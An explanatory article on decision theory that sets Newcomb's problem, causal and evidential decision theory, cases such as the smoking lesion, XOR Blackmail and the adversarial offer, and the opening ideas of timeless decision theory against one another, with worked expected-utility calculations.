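# Timeless Decision Theory: How to Choose When a Predictor Has Simulated You

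## Newcomb's problem and the ideas needed to discuss it

Under timeless decision theory (TDT), an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of the computation that produces its decision, wherever that computation runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed TDT in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) as an alternative to two older theories whose supporters had debated each other for about forty years. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest conditional expected utility when the act is taken as evidence, which is roughly the act the agent would be gladdest to learn it had chosen.

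Evidential and causal decision theory agree on most ordinary choices, because an act is usually a sign of a good result only when it helps cause that result. They disagree when an act is a sign of a good result that it does nothing to cause, as in Newcomb's problem, which started the dispute.

### The problem and its origin

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in box B if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this. The predictor has gone away, and nothing anyone does now will change what is in box B.

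| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the puzzle in 1960, according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts, and published a paper on it in 1969. Newcomb favored taking only box B, while Nozick favored taking both, though not strongly. After Martin Gardner described the puzzle in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, Nozick read the readers' letters and reported on them in a second column, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 people who tried to resolve the paradox,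 89 would take only box B and 37 would take both. The other 22 suggested some way of cheating or denied that the situation was possible.

The predictor need not be supernatural. Nozick suggested a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains and applies a theory of human psychology. The predictor might also work by simulating the agent, though this brings further complications. An earlier state of the agent shapes both the forecast and the later choice, so nothing travels backwards in time. Nozick also stipulated that box B stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to choose at random, for instance by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky drops that rule and assumes that the predictor forecasts equally well however the agent decides.

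### Expected utility by evidence and by causes

Both theories rank acts by expected utility, which is the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why this matters through the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not she studies. If she has a 90% chance of passing when she studies and a 20% chance when she does not, studying can easily be worth the lost fun. The probabilities therefore have to depend on the act, and the two theories disagree about what kind of dependence counts.

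EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. Write *a* for an act, *x* for a possible outcome and *u(x)* for its utility. The value of the act is

V(a) = Σ u(x) · P(x | a)

with the sum running over all the outcomes. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, and that utility is proportional to money. Then:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
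- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An evidential decision theorist takes only box B, and would do so even if the predictor were far less accurate. Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000*p*, and two-boxing has an expected value of 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*. One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, or *p* > 0.5005. Many of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner did this calculation and considered the problem solved.

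The predictor must be accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Slate points out that someone who predicted one-boxing every time would have been right about more than 70% of Gardner's readers. But that predictor would fill box B for everyone, so the agent's choice would be no evidence about the box, and an evidential theorist would take both. Under EDT, an agent should one-box only if the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the sum in box A to the sum that may be in box B.

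CDT replaces the conditional probability with a causal one:

U(a) = Σ u(x) · P(x | do(a))

Here P(x | do(a)) is the probability that *x* would come about if the agent were to do *a*, leaving in place everything that the act does not affect. The contents of box B are among the things left in place. Whatever probability *q* the agent gives to the box being full, it is the same *q* for both acts:

- One-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000
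- Two-boxing: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *q*, and the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison. This is the dominance argument in numbers. If one act does better than another in every state of the world, and the agent cannot affect which state obtains, the agent should choose that act. Several of Gardner's correspondents mistook this for an attempt to outwit the predictor, and Nozick corrected them. Two-boxers fully expect to find box B empty and leave with $1,000, but they still think taking both boxes is right.

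The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and causal theorists had other ways of writing their formula before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the idea to a letter of 1972 in which Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting each state by the probability of a conditional: "if I were to do *a*, this state would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed that version in 1978. David Lewis, in 1981, instead had the agent list every hypothesis *K* about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the act, and weight each by its plain, unconditional probability:

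U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(K and a)

In Newcomb's problem the two hypotheses amount to "box B is full" and "box B is empty", with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*, so Lewis's formula gives the same sums as before.

The two conditional probabilities correspond to two ways of supposing something, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates with the German nuclear programme of the Second World War. If the programme had succeeded in 1944, Hitler would likely have used the weapons. But if we suppose that it did in fact succeed, we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented him from using them, since we know that he didn't. CDT evaluates acts under the first kind of supposition and EDT under the second.

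### Causal diagrams and interventions

Pearl's diagrams make the difference exact. A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to something it directly affects. In the example that Yudkowsky uses, the season affects both whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Each variable has a probability given its direct causes, and the probability of any complete state of affairs is the product:

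P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

Someone who sees a wet sidewalk has reason to think that it has rained, unless they have just emptied a bucket of water over it. Pearl works out the effect of the bucket with an operation called an intervention. He sets "wet" directly and cuts the arrows that lead into it, which deletes the factor P(wet | rain, sprinkler) from the product and leaves the other factors unchanged. The intervention makes the sidewalk more likely to be slippery but doesn't change the probabilities of rain or of each season.

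*Functional Decision Theory*, the 2017 paper in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out a successor to TDT, includes a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem. In the diagram, the agent's predisposition affects both the act and the prediction, and the prediction affects box B. The act and box B together determine the outcome. Observing the act therefore provides information about the predisposition, and so about the box. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from predisposition to act, which also removes the correlation between the act and the box.

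Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of the debate between the two camps comes down to this distinction between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. As Schwarz explains their proposal, everyone could use the same evidential formula and disagree only over whether to count the agent's act as an intervention. An intervention to one-box leaves the probability of the million unchanged. The proposal identifies the disagreement well but doesn't resolve it. Unlike the person who empties the bucket, who stands outside the system of season, rain and sprinkler, the agent in Newcomb's problem makes a choice that has causes inside the diagram, and the predictor has studied those causes.

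### The chewing-gum case

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a problem as "Newcomblike" when an act gives evidence about the world beyond its causal effects. Some problems that fit this description make evidential reasoning look foolish. In Yudkowsky's example, people who chew gum die of throat abscesses much more often than people who do not. Researchers then discover a gene, CGTA, that causes the abscesses and also inclines its carriers to chew gum. The gum itself is protective, since it helps to kill the bacteria responsible. The death rates are these:

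| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

In each row the chewers do better. They can still do much worse overall, because most of them carry the gene. Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers are carriers:

- Chewers: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% die
- Abstainers: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8% die

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Yudkowsky's own overall death rates are 90% for chewers and 10% for abstainers, but no mix of carriers and non-carriers could produce those rates from this table, because the rate for chewers cannot be above 89% and the rate for abstainers cannot be below 11%.

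A straightforward application of EDT uses the overall rates. If an agent's only evidence about the gene is its own choice, deciding to chew should make it 90% confident that it carries the gene, so under EDT it should not chew. Under CDT, the agent cuts the arrow from gene to chewing, so the probability of carrying the gene is a fixed *g* whatever the agent does. The risk of death is then 8% + 81% × *g* with gum and 11% + 88% × *g* without. If half the population carries the gene, the risk is 48.5% with gum and 55% without. Gum lowers the risk for every value of *g*, by 3 percentage points if nobody carries the gene and by 10 if everybody does. This calculation has the same form as the one that led to two-boxing, and here the conclusion seems plainly right.

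Philosophers call this kind of case Solomon's problem, after Gibbard and Harper's version about King Solomon, or the smoking lesion, after a version in which one inherited condition causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky chose gum because readers know that smoking really does cause cancer, which would interfere with the thought experiment. Some defenders of EDT deny that their theory forbids chewing the gum. Their reply, known as the tickle defence, is that if the gene works by producing a craving, an agent who has noticed the craving already has the evidence of the gene, and chewing adds none.

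### Nozick's question

Nozick had already presented one-boxers with a similar case. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines its carriers toward scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball. Should he choose baseball because that choice would make it more likely that he is the healthy man's son? In Gardner's column, Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice of career cannot change who his father was, only what he believes about it.

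But the contents of box B are already settled too. Nozick therefore asked one-boxers what difference between the cases could justify ignoring the evidence when deciding whether to chew the gum but following it in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper held that the two problems have the same structure. Nozick favoured two-boxing but was more careful. He argued that a clear case does not decide an unclear one merely because nobody can say how they differ, since whatever makes one of them harder may also be a reason to decide it differently. He thought anyone who presses the parallel has to explain why Newcomb's problem is less clear.

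Yudkowsky first tries to answer this by considering what an agent would resolve to do in advance. If a causal decision theorist could make an unbreakable resolution before the predictor examines anyone, he would resolve to take only box B, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill the box. He has no such reason to swear off gum, since a resolution can't change his genes. So the two problems differ even by CDT's own standards.

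This difference exists only before the prediction is made, so a causal theorist can accept it and still take both boxes afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a position, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. A one-boxer who made no resolution beforehand still has to explain how the choice, when it is made, is connected to the contents of the box in a way that chewing gum is not connected to the gene.

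## Deciding by causes and deciding by evidence

Causal theorists think there is no difference between the two cases for the one-boxer to explain, because the choice is evidence of what is in the box without causing it, just as chewing gum is evidence of the gene without causing it. On this view, an agent who one-boxes to make a full box more probable mistakes a sign of good fortune for a way of getting it. David Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news".

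### The case for taking both boxes

Gibbard and Harper (1981) hold in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* that a rational person facing a major decision considers what would happen if they performed each possible act. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever box B contains, so two-boxing dominates.

Causal and evidential theorists both accept dominance reasoning but disagree about when an agent may use it. Without some restriction, it would justify a student who refuses to study because she will either pass or fail anyway. Causal theorists require that the act have no influence on which state obtains, which rules out the student's argument but not the two-boxer's. Evidential theorists also require that the act give no evidence about the state, which rules out the two-boxer's argument because two-boxing is strong evidence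 of an empty box.

Nozick used a thought experiment to make the causal condition feel sufficient. Suppose box B has an open back, and a friend sitting behind it can see inside. The friend may not speak, but you know they would advise you to take both boxes whether B is full or empty. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, asks why you shouldn't follow advice that you can already predict.

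The standard argument for one-boxing is known by the question one-boxers ask, "Why ain'cha rich?" Causal theorists accept that one-boxers usually end up richer. Schwarz, who would take both boxes, grants that almost everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars while most two-boxers get $1,000. He still calls one-boxing irrational, because two-boxing guarantees the extra $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, report a similar and influential reply from the philosopher James Joyce, who argues that whether the money is there is a fixed feature of the agent's situation, and that only the two-boxer makes the best of that situation. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes the contrast as one between doing your best to improve the world you are in and giving yourself good news about it.

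### A predictor who only sorts people into categories

One-boxing is most tempting when the predictor is almost never wrong, but such a predictor seems far-fetched. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, has said that no real person has ever faced the problem or ever will, even with a predictor who is right only 90% of the time. Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, disagrees. The two theories conflict once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, and Neal thinks someone with enough money and few scruples could predict more accurately than that today.

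Neal's predictor sorts people into categories and records how often people in each category take one box. The categories can be ordinary ones, such as place of birth, height, brain volume, or whether someone has taken a philosophy course. Groups differ on average in nearly every habit anyone has measured, so it would be a coincidence if they all took one box at the same rate.

In one of Neal's stories, the participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. The figures below show one way to get that accuracy, assuming the predictor fills the box for every Italian and leaves it empty for every Norwegian.

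| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Contents of box B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Italians | 400 | 100 | $1,000,000 |
| 500 Norwegians | 100 | 400 | $0 |

400 of the 500 one-boxers find the million and 400 of the 500 two-boxers find box B empty, so the predictor predicts 80% of each group correctly. One-boxers win $800,000 on average and two-boxers win $201,000. An evidential agent would calculate the same values for the two acts.

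In each row of the table, two-boxers win $1,000 more than one-boxers. Among the Italians, two-boxers win $1,001,000 and one-boxers $1,000,000. Among the Norwegians, two-boxers win $1,000 and one-boxers nothing. One-boxers do better overall only because most of them are Italian. The chewing-gum table had the same pattern.

Real categories would be less symmetrical, and the predictor would need some randomness to be equally accurate about both kinds of people. Let *w* be a category's share of the population, *q* the proportion of its members who one-box, and *p* the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for them. Summing over the categories gives

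- Accuracy for one-boxers: Σ *pqw* / Σ *qw*
- Accuracy for two-boxers: Σ (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*w* / Σ (1 − *q*)*w*

The predictor chooses the values of *p* that make it equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. In one of Neal's examples, 5% of people one-box in a category containing 80% of the population, and 55% one-box in the category containing the other 20%. A predictor who always forecasts the majority choice in each category would be right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. Forecasting one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the larger category brings both figures to 77%.

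To find the values of *q*, Neal has the predictor deceive a sample of people by telling them that the system already works with a stated accuracy, then watch what they choose. Asking a hypothetical question isn't enough, because people's answers are a poor guide to what they would do with a million dollars at stake. If the sample's choices don't allow the stated accuracy, the predictor tries another figure on a new sample. The predictor can then tell later participants truthfully how accurate it is.

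A psychology experiment lends this some support. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the same session, and 65% took only one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Those figures are probably too high, as Neal points out, because the researchers picked the rule using the same 40 people. The participants also had only about a dollar at stake.

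The participants' knowledge poses a harder problem than accuracy does. An Italian who knows how the predictor treats Italians already knows that her box is full. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so even an evidential agent would take both boxes. Neal therefore requires that nothing a participant knows, including the course of her own deliberation, should change her estimate of how likely the prediction is to be right. The townspeople can meet this requirement if they don't know which traits the predictor uses. But someone who thinks of an unusual argument for two-boxing may well doubt that a predictor who knows only her category anticipated it.

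Neal calculated what participants should believe in several such cases, assuming the predictor is 70% accurate. A participant who has no reason to think one category differs from another should stay at 70%. In one lopsided case, a participant who knows she belongs to a small category, and has definite expectations about how people choose, should drop to 29% after taking both boxes. Neal concedes that only experiment could show whether a real set-up would satisfy the requirement. He needs only a set-up we can imagine without magic, so that we can ask what to do in it. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts, and he believes CDT itself favours one-boxing in that case.

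### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

A statistical predictor makes Newcomb's problem look more like a medical case, and Neal bases his argument for two-boxing on that resemblance. He begins with the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Ahmed and Neal agree that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case.

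Ahmed can agree because of the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed at length. Once a smoker has noticed the desire that the lesion gives her, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion:

P(lesion | desire, smoke) = P(lesion | desire, don't smoke)

In the chewing-gum case, an evidential agent who has noticed her craving therefore assigns the same probability to having the gene whether or not she chews. Her calculation then gives the same results as CDT's, so she chews without having reasoned about causes.

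Neal finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever". He suspects that people approve of smoking because they understand the causal story, and that evidential theorists later found another argument for the same answer. This guess about psychology doesn't show that the defence fails. Ahmed concludes that anyone who can feel the tickle isn't in a genuine Newcomb problem, so the case cannot count against EDT.

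Neal then alters the case to remove the tickle. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the medical facts, and the lesion inclines its carriers towards a way of making decisions, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke. No craving distinguishes the carriers beforehand, so deciding to smoke gives an agent new evidence that they have the lesion, and an evidential agent should apparently abstain.

Ahmed and Eells had both considered such a lesion and rejected it. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation. Causal and evidential reasoning agree for those people, so the lesion must work through something other than their decision rule. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells argued that all rational people use the correct rule, whether or not they have the lesion. Neal replies that careful people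 have made mistakes about decision theory for decades, as the dispute over Newcomb's problem shows.

These replies make the altered case conceivable, but the agreement about the original case doesn't extend to it, because people were judging a lesion that gives its carriers a craving. An evidential theorist could say that one should abstain in this much stranger world, and Neal admits that his verdict rests on intuition.

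### The same prediction for everyone

Neal next considers an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for the whole population. The predictor samples the population, estimates what share of people one-box, and fills everyone's box if that share is above half. Otherwise it leaves every box empty. Participants know that the share is either 80% or 20% but have no idea which.

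Consider a participant who thinks the two figures equally likely and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, she should raise her estimate that most people do the same:

P(80% one-box | she one-boxes) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, two-boxing makes her 80% confident that the boxes are empty. Her evidential values are again $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing, so under EDT she should take one box.

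The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument doesn't support one-boxing here. If anyone's box is full, everyone's is, so the two-boxers always get $1,000 more than the one-boxers in the same game. But because each player took their own choice as a sign of what the majority would do, the one-boxers expected to be rich and the two-boxers expected to be poor.

A one-boxer could instead compare people across many populations. One-boxers are more likely to live where most others one-box too, so they will be richer on average. Neal considers this comparison in a similar problem and answers that nobody controls which population they belong to. The two sides already disagreed about whether such control matters, so an evidential theorist need not accept this answer. But the impersonal problem removes one source of one-boxing intuitions, the feeling that the predictor has looked into this particular person and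 seen what she will do.

Neal applies the same reasoning to elections. A voter supports the liberal candidate because she is tolerant, but she is also conscientious, and most conscientious people support the conservative. If she votes, she has evidence that other conscientious people will vote too, which is bad news for her candidate. Under EDT, that is a reason to stay at home, though Neal finds it a bizarre one. A selfish voter who reasons causally would probably stay at home as well, but only because voting takes time and one vote is very unlikely to change the result.

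### Paying for news

The most awkward cases for EDT involve paying for information or good omens. Suppose a person may have a lesion that would affect her decision rule, and she can pay a small sum to find out. The knowledge has no other use. A causal agent would smoke whatever the result, so she keeps her money. Neal thinks an evidential agent would pay for the test and then smoke whatever the result, because once she knows, smoking is no longer evidence about the lesion. He considers this clearly irrational, since she will smoke either way and could have saved the fee.

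Ahmed has answered the philosopher John Pollock's version of this objection, in which a $500 test reveals the gene that Newcomb's predictor relies on. Ahmed thinks the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because her act is evidence of what is in the box only before it. Different acts can therefore be rational at the two times. He says that insisting this change cannot matter unless the agent also learns something about causes would "beg the question against EDT".

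The reply is consistent, though it commits evidential theorists to more than Neal's example suggests. Whether an evidential agent buys the test depends on what buying it indicates. In Neal's case only evidential reasoners would want the test, so paying for it is a sign of good health, and the agent can get this good news and still smoke. If paying isn't a sign of anything, the test is a bad bargain. In the town of Norwegians and Italians, an evidential agent who stays ignorant takes one box and expects $800,000. If she learned her category first, she would take both boxes, which before the test she expects to bring her $501,000, minus the fee. She would refuse the test even if it were free, and would pay to avoid hearing the result.

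Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a case called XOR Blackmail that they consider immune to the tickle defence. A woman has heard a rumour that termites infest her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

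- The rumour is false, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The rumour is true, and she will not pay on receiving it.

Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that the house is sound and refusing is evidence of termites. Under EDT she therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. A causal agent throws the letter away, because paying does nothing about termites. The correlation between paying and having a sound house comes entirely from the predictor's rule for sending letters. She can't explain it by a craving, since termites don't affect what she wants.

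### When no act dominates

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows causal decision theory can ignore the probability that box B is full, because taking both boxes is better whether it is full or empty. In problems where no act is better in every case, she needs the probability of each case, and these probabilities may change as she makes up her mind.

Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978) retells an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, as Death had expected. Gibbard and Harper suppose the man knows that Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions, and that he will die only if the book names the city he is in.

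Soares and Levinstein put numbers on the case. The agent values her life at $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death predicts perfectly. Let *s* be her confidence that she will stay in Damascus, which is therefore also her confidence that Death will be there. Under CDT:

- Stay: 1,000 × (1 − *s*)
- Flee: 1,000 × *s* − 1

If she is 90% confident of staying, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899, so she leans towards fleeing. But that makes it more likely that Death is in Aleppo, so staying looks better. The two options are worth the same when *s*, her probability of staying, is 0.5005.

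According to Soares and Levinstein, Joyce and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius think deliberation should end at that balance point. An agent shouldn't act on her first calculation, because it is evidence about what she will do and so about where Death is. She should keep revising the calculation until it stops changing. Joyce then permits either act. Arntzenius thinks CDT settles only what she should believe at that point, not what she should do.

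This ends the wavering, but at the balance point the agent oddly values each option at $499.50, as if she had an even chance of living, even though she knows that Death is never wrong. An evidential agent expects to die in either city, so she stays in Damascus to save the dollar. Still, a causal agent loses at most that dollar by reasoning differently, and she can fairly attribute the rest of her loss to the situation.

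Ahmed uses a two-stage case to turn a causal complaint back on causal theorists. They tell one-boxers, "You could have done better." In his Newcomb insurance problem, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are these:

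| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is 80% accurate, betting on "right" gains $5 on average, so a causal agent makes that bet once she has chosen her boxes. But whether she took one box or two, she would have ended up with $50 more by making the other choice and betting on "wrong". The same complaint applies to an evidential agent, so Ahmed argues that it can't be used to choose between the theories. Neal answers that no ordinary predictor could set up this problem. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks Newcomb cases support CDT, while other examples of Ahmed's, which depend on determinism, support EDT.

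### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a causal agent gives up a safe option. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding $3. On average he gets back $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of $0.25. An evidential agent makes this calculation and declines to buy.

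A causal agent does not count his own choice as evidence about the boxes. He asks how likely each box is to hold money, given what he believed before choosing. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. Then:

- P(money in box 1) = *p*₀ + *p*₂
- P(money in box 2) = *p*₀ + *p*₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums total 1 + *p*₀, and at least one of the sums must be 50% or more. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from one of the boxes, and he buys it. Once he has paid, he sees his purchase as evidence, agrees with the seller that the box is worth only $0.75, and regrets buying it.

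Joyce's reply about making the best of a bad situation doesn't help here, because the buyer could have kept his dollar. The seller also doesn't need to be especially good at predicting. With 55% accuracy, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would still value one of them at $0.05 or more above its price, and the seller would still make about $0.05 on each sale. People are predictable enough for this in rock-paper-scissors. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more of them than it lost.

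A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He has lost $0.20, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a series of offers that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

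Causal theorists already accept that an agent may want to commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines her and yet want to two-box afterwards, because by then she can no longer influence the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. His view of the purchase changes only because he treats it as an event to forecast on Monday and as a choice to make on Tuesday.

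The buyer could defend himself by tossing a coin to pick a box. If the seller cannot foresee the toss, he finds money at least half the time and gains $0.50 or more on average. But a causal agent never strictly prefers tossing a coin. He would consider it only when he values the boxes equally, and he may then break the tie some other way, such as alphabetically. The seller could also watch for coins and empty both boxes if she sees one. Choosing at random would then lose the buyer about $1, so a causal agent would choose a box without the coin and lose money as before. And if the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its source code can predict its choice.

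Another defence adds a condition to CDT. A choice is "ratifiable" if it still looks best, by causal reasoning, to an agent who is sure she will make it. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem. In the adversarial offer nothing is ratifiable:

- If the buyer is sure he will buy box 1, the money is probably in box 2, and the reverse holds if he is sure he will buy box 2.
- If he is sure he will buy neither, both boxes probably hold $3, and he should buy one.

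If the buyer has a coin that the seller can't predict, choosing each box half the time becomes ratifiable. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty for anyone she expects to randomise, that option isn't ratifiable either, since a buyer who is sure he will toss the coin would rather keep his dollar. The causal theorist could insist that agents can always hide whether they will randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well deny that Newcomb problems are possible.

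They call the adversarial offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but it counts against comparing acts by a single set of probabilities that ignores the act itself, not against two-boxing. None of the buyer's three options dominates, so the argument about the friend behind box B has no counterpart here. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a repair in which the buyer considers several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each purchase by the distribution that is worst for it. He then buys nothing. The same agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better on every distribution. A causal theorist can therefore keep the dominance argument and refuse the seller, but only by giving up ordinary expected utility.

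## Timeless decision theory: choosing the output of a computation

Timeless decision theory keeps most of CDT's method. The agent still draws a causal diagram, intervenes on one variable, and picks the option with the best expected result. But while a CDT agent intervenes on its own physical act, a TDT agent intervenes on the output of the computation that produces the act. Everything else that depends on that output changes with it, including an accurate prediction.

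Yudkowsky first adds a new kind of variable to causal diagrams, for a reason unrelated to decisions. He then has the agent represent its own choice with one of these variables.

### Two calculators

Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one in a sealed envelope to Outer Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place, an assistant rolls another die and adds the number in the envelope. The two sums aren't independent. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the envelope must hold at least a 4, so the sum on Neptune can't be less than 5. A diagram that shows only the two local dice and the two sums misses this connection. It also needs the original die as a common cause of both sums.

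Pearl's method works only if the diagram includes every such common cause. This requirement is called the Markov condition. Once we know each variable's direct causes, the remaining uncertainty about one variable must be independent of the remaining uncertainty about the others. The repaired dice diagram meets this condition, because someone who knows the number in the envelope learns nothing more about the sum on Neptune from the sum in Mongolia. Statisticians say that the number "screens off" each sum from the other.

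Yudkowsky then replaces the dice with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. At 5pm on Tuesday, both will compute 678 × 987 and display the answer. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. You visit both beforehand and inspect every transistor to confirm that they will multiply correctly. You don't do the multiplication yourself, but someone trustworthy tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You have no reason to favour either number, so you give each a probability of 50%.

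In an ordinary causal diagram, the factory that made the calculators explains why they are in similar states, and the state of each calculator explains what appears on its screen. You already know both states, so nothing in the diagram still connects the two screens. It therefore treats them as independent:

P(both show 669,186) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

But both calculators will show the same number, so the probability should be 0.5.

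| | Ordinary diagram | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both show 669,186 | 25% | 50% |
| Both show 669,168 | 25% | 50% |
| They show different numbers | 50% | 0% |

Someone who bet according to the ordinary diagram would lose money. She would pay up to $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168, though that ticket can never pay out. She would also refuse to pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168, because she would give it a 75% chance of winning and value it at about $1.58. One of those two results must occur, so buying the ticket would guarantee a profit of ten cents.

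With dice, full knowledge of the physical set-up removes every connection between the two places, but with calculators a connection remains. Even if you know every physical fact about both machines, you still don't know what 678 × 987 is. This uncertainty about what follows from things you already know is called logical uncertainty.

### Computation nodes

Yudkowsky repairs the diagram by adding a variable for the unknown product, with an arrow to each screen. Call this computation node *N*. The probability that both screens show 669,186 is now

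P(N = 669,186) × 1 × 1 + P(N = 669,168) × 0 × 0 = 0.5

The node behaves like any other hidden common cause. If you do the same calculation on a third calculator and see 669,186, you become confident about what both distant screens show. Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) describes three slightly unreliable machines that all compute 123 × 456, where two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. You would treat each display as evidence about the true product, much as you might treat a wet sidewalk as evidence of rain, and conclude that the machine showing 56,086 had probably made an error.

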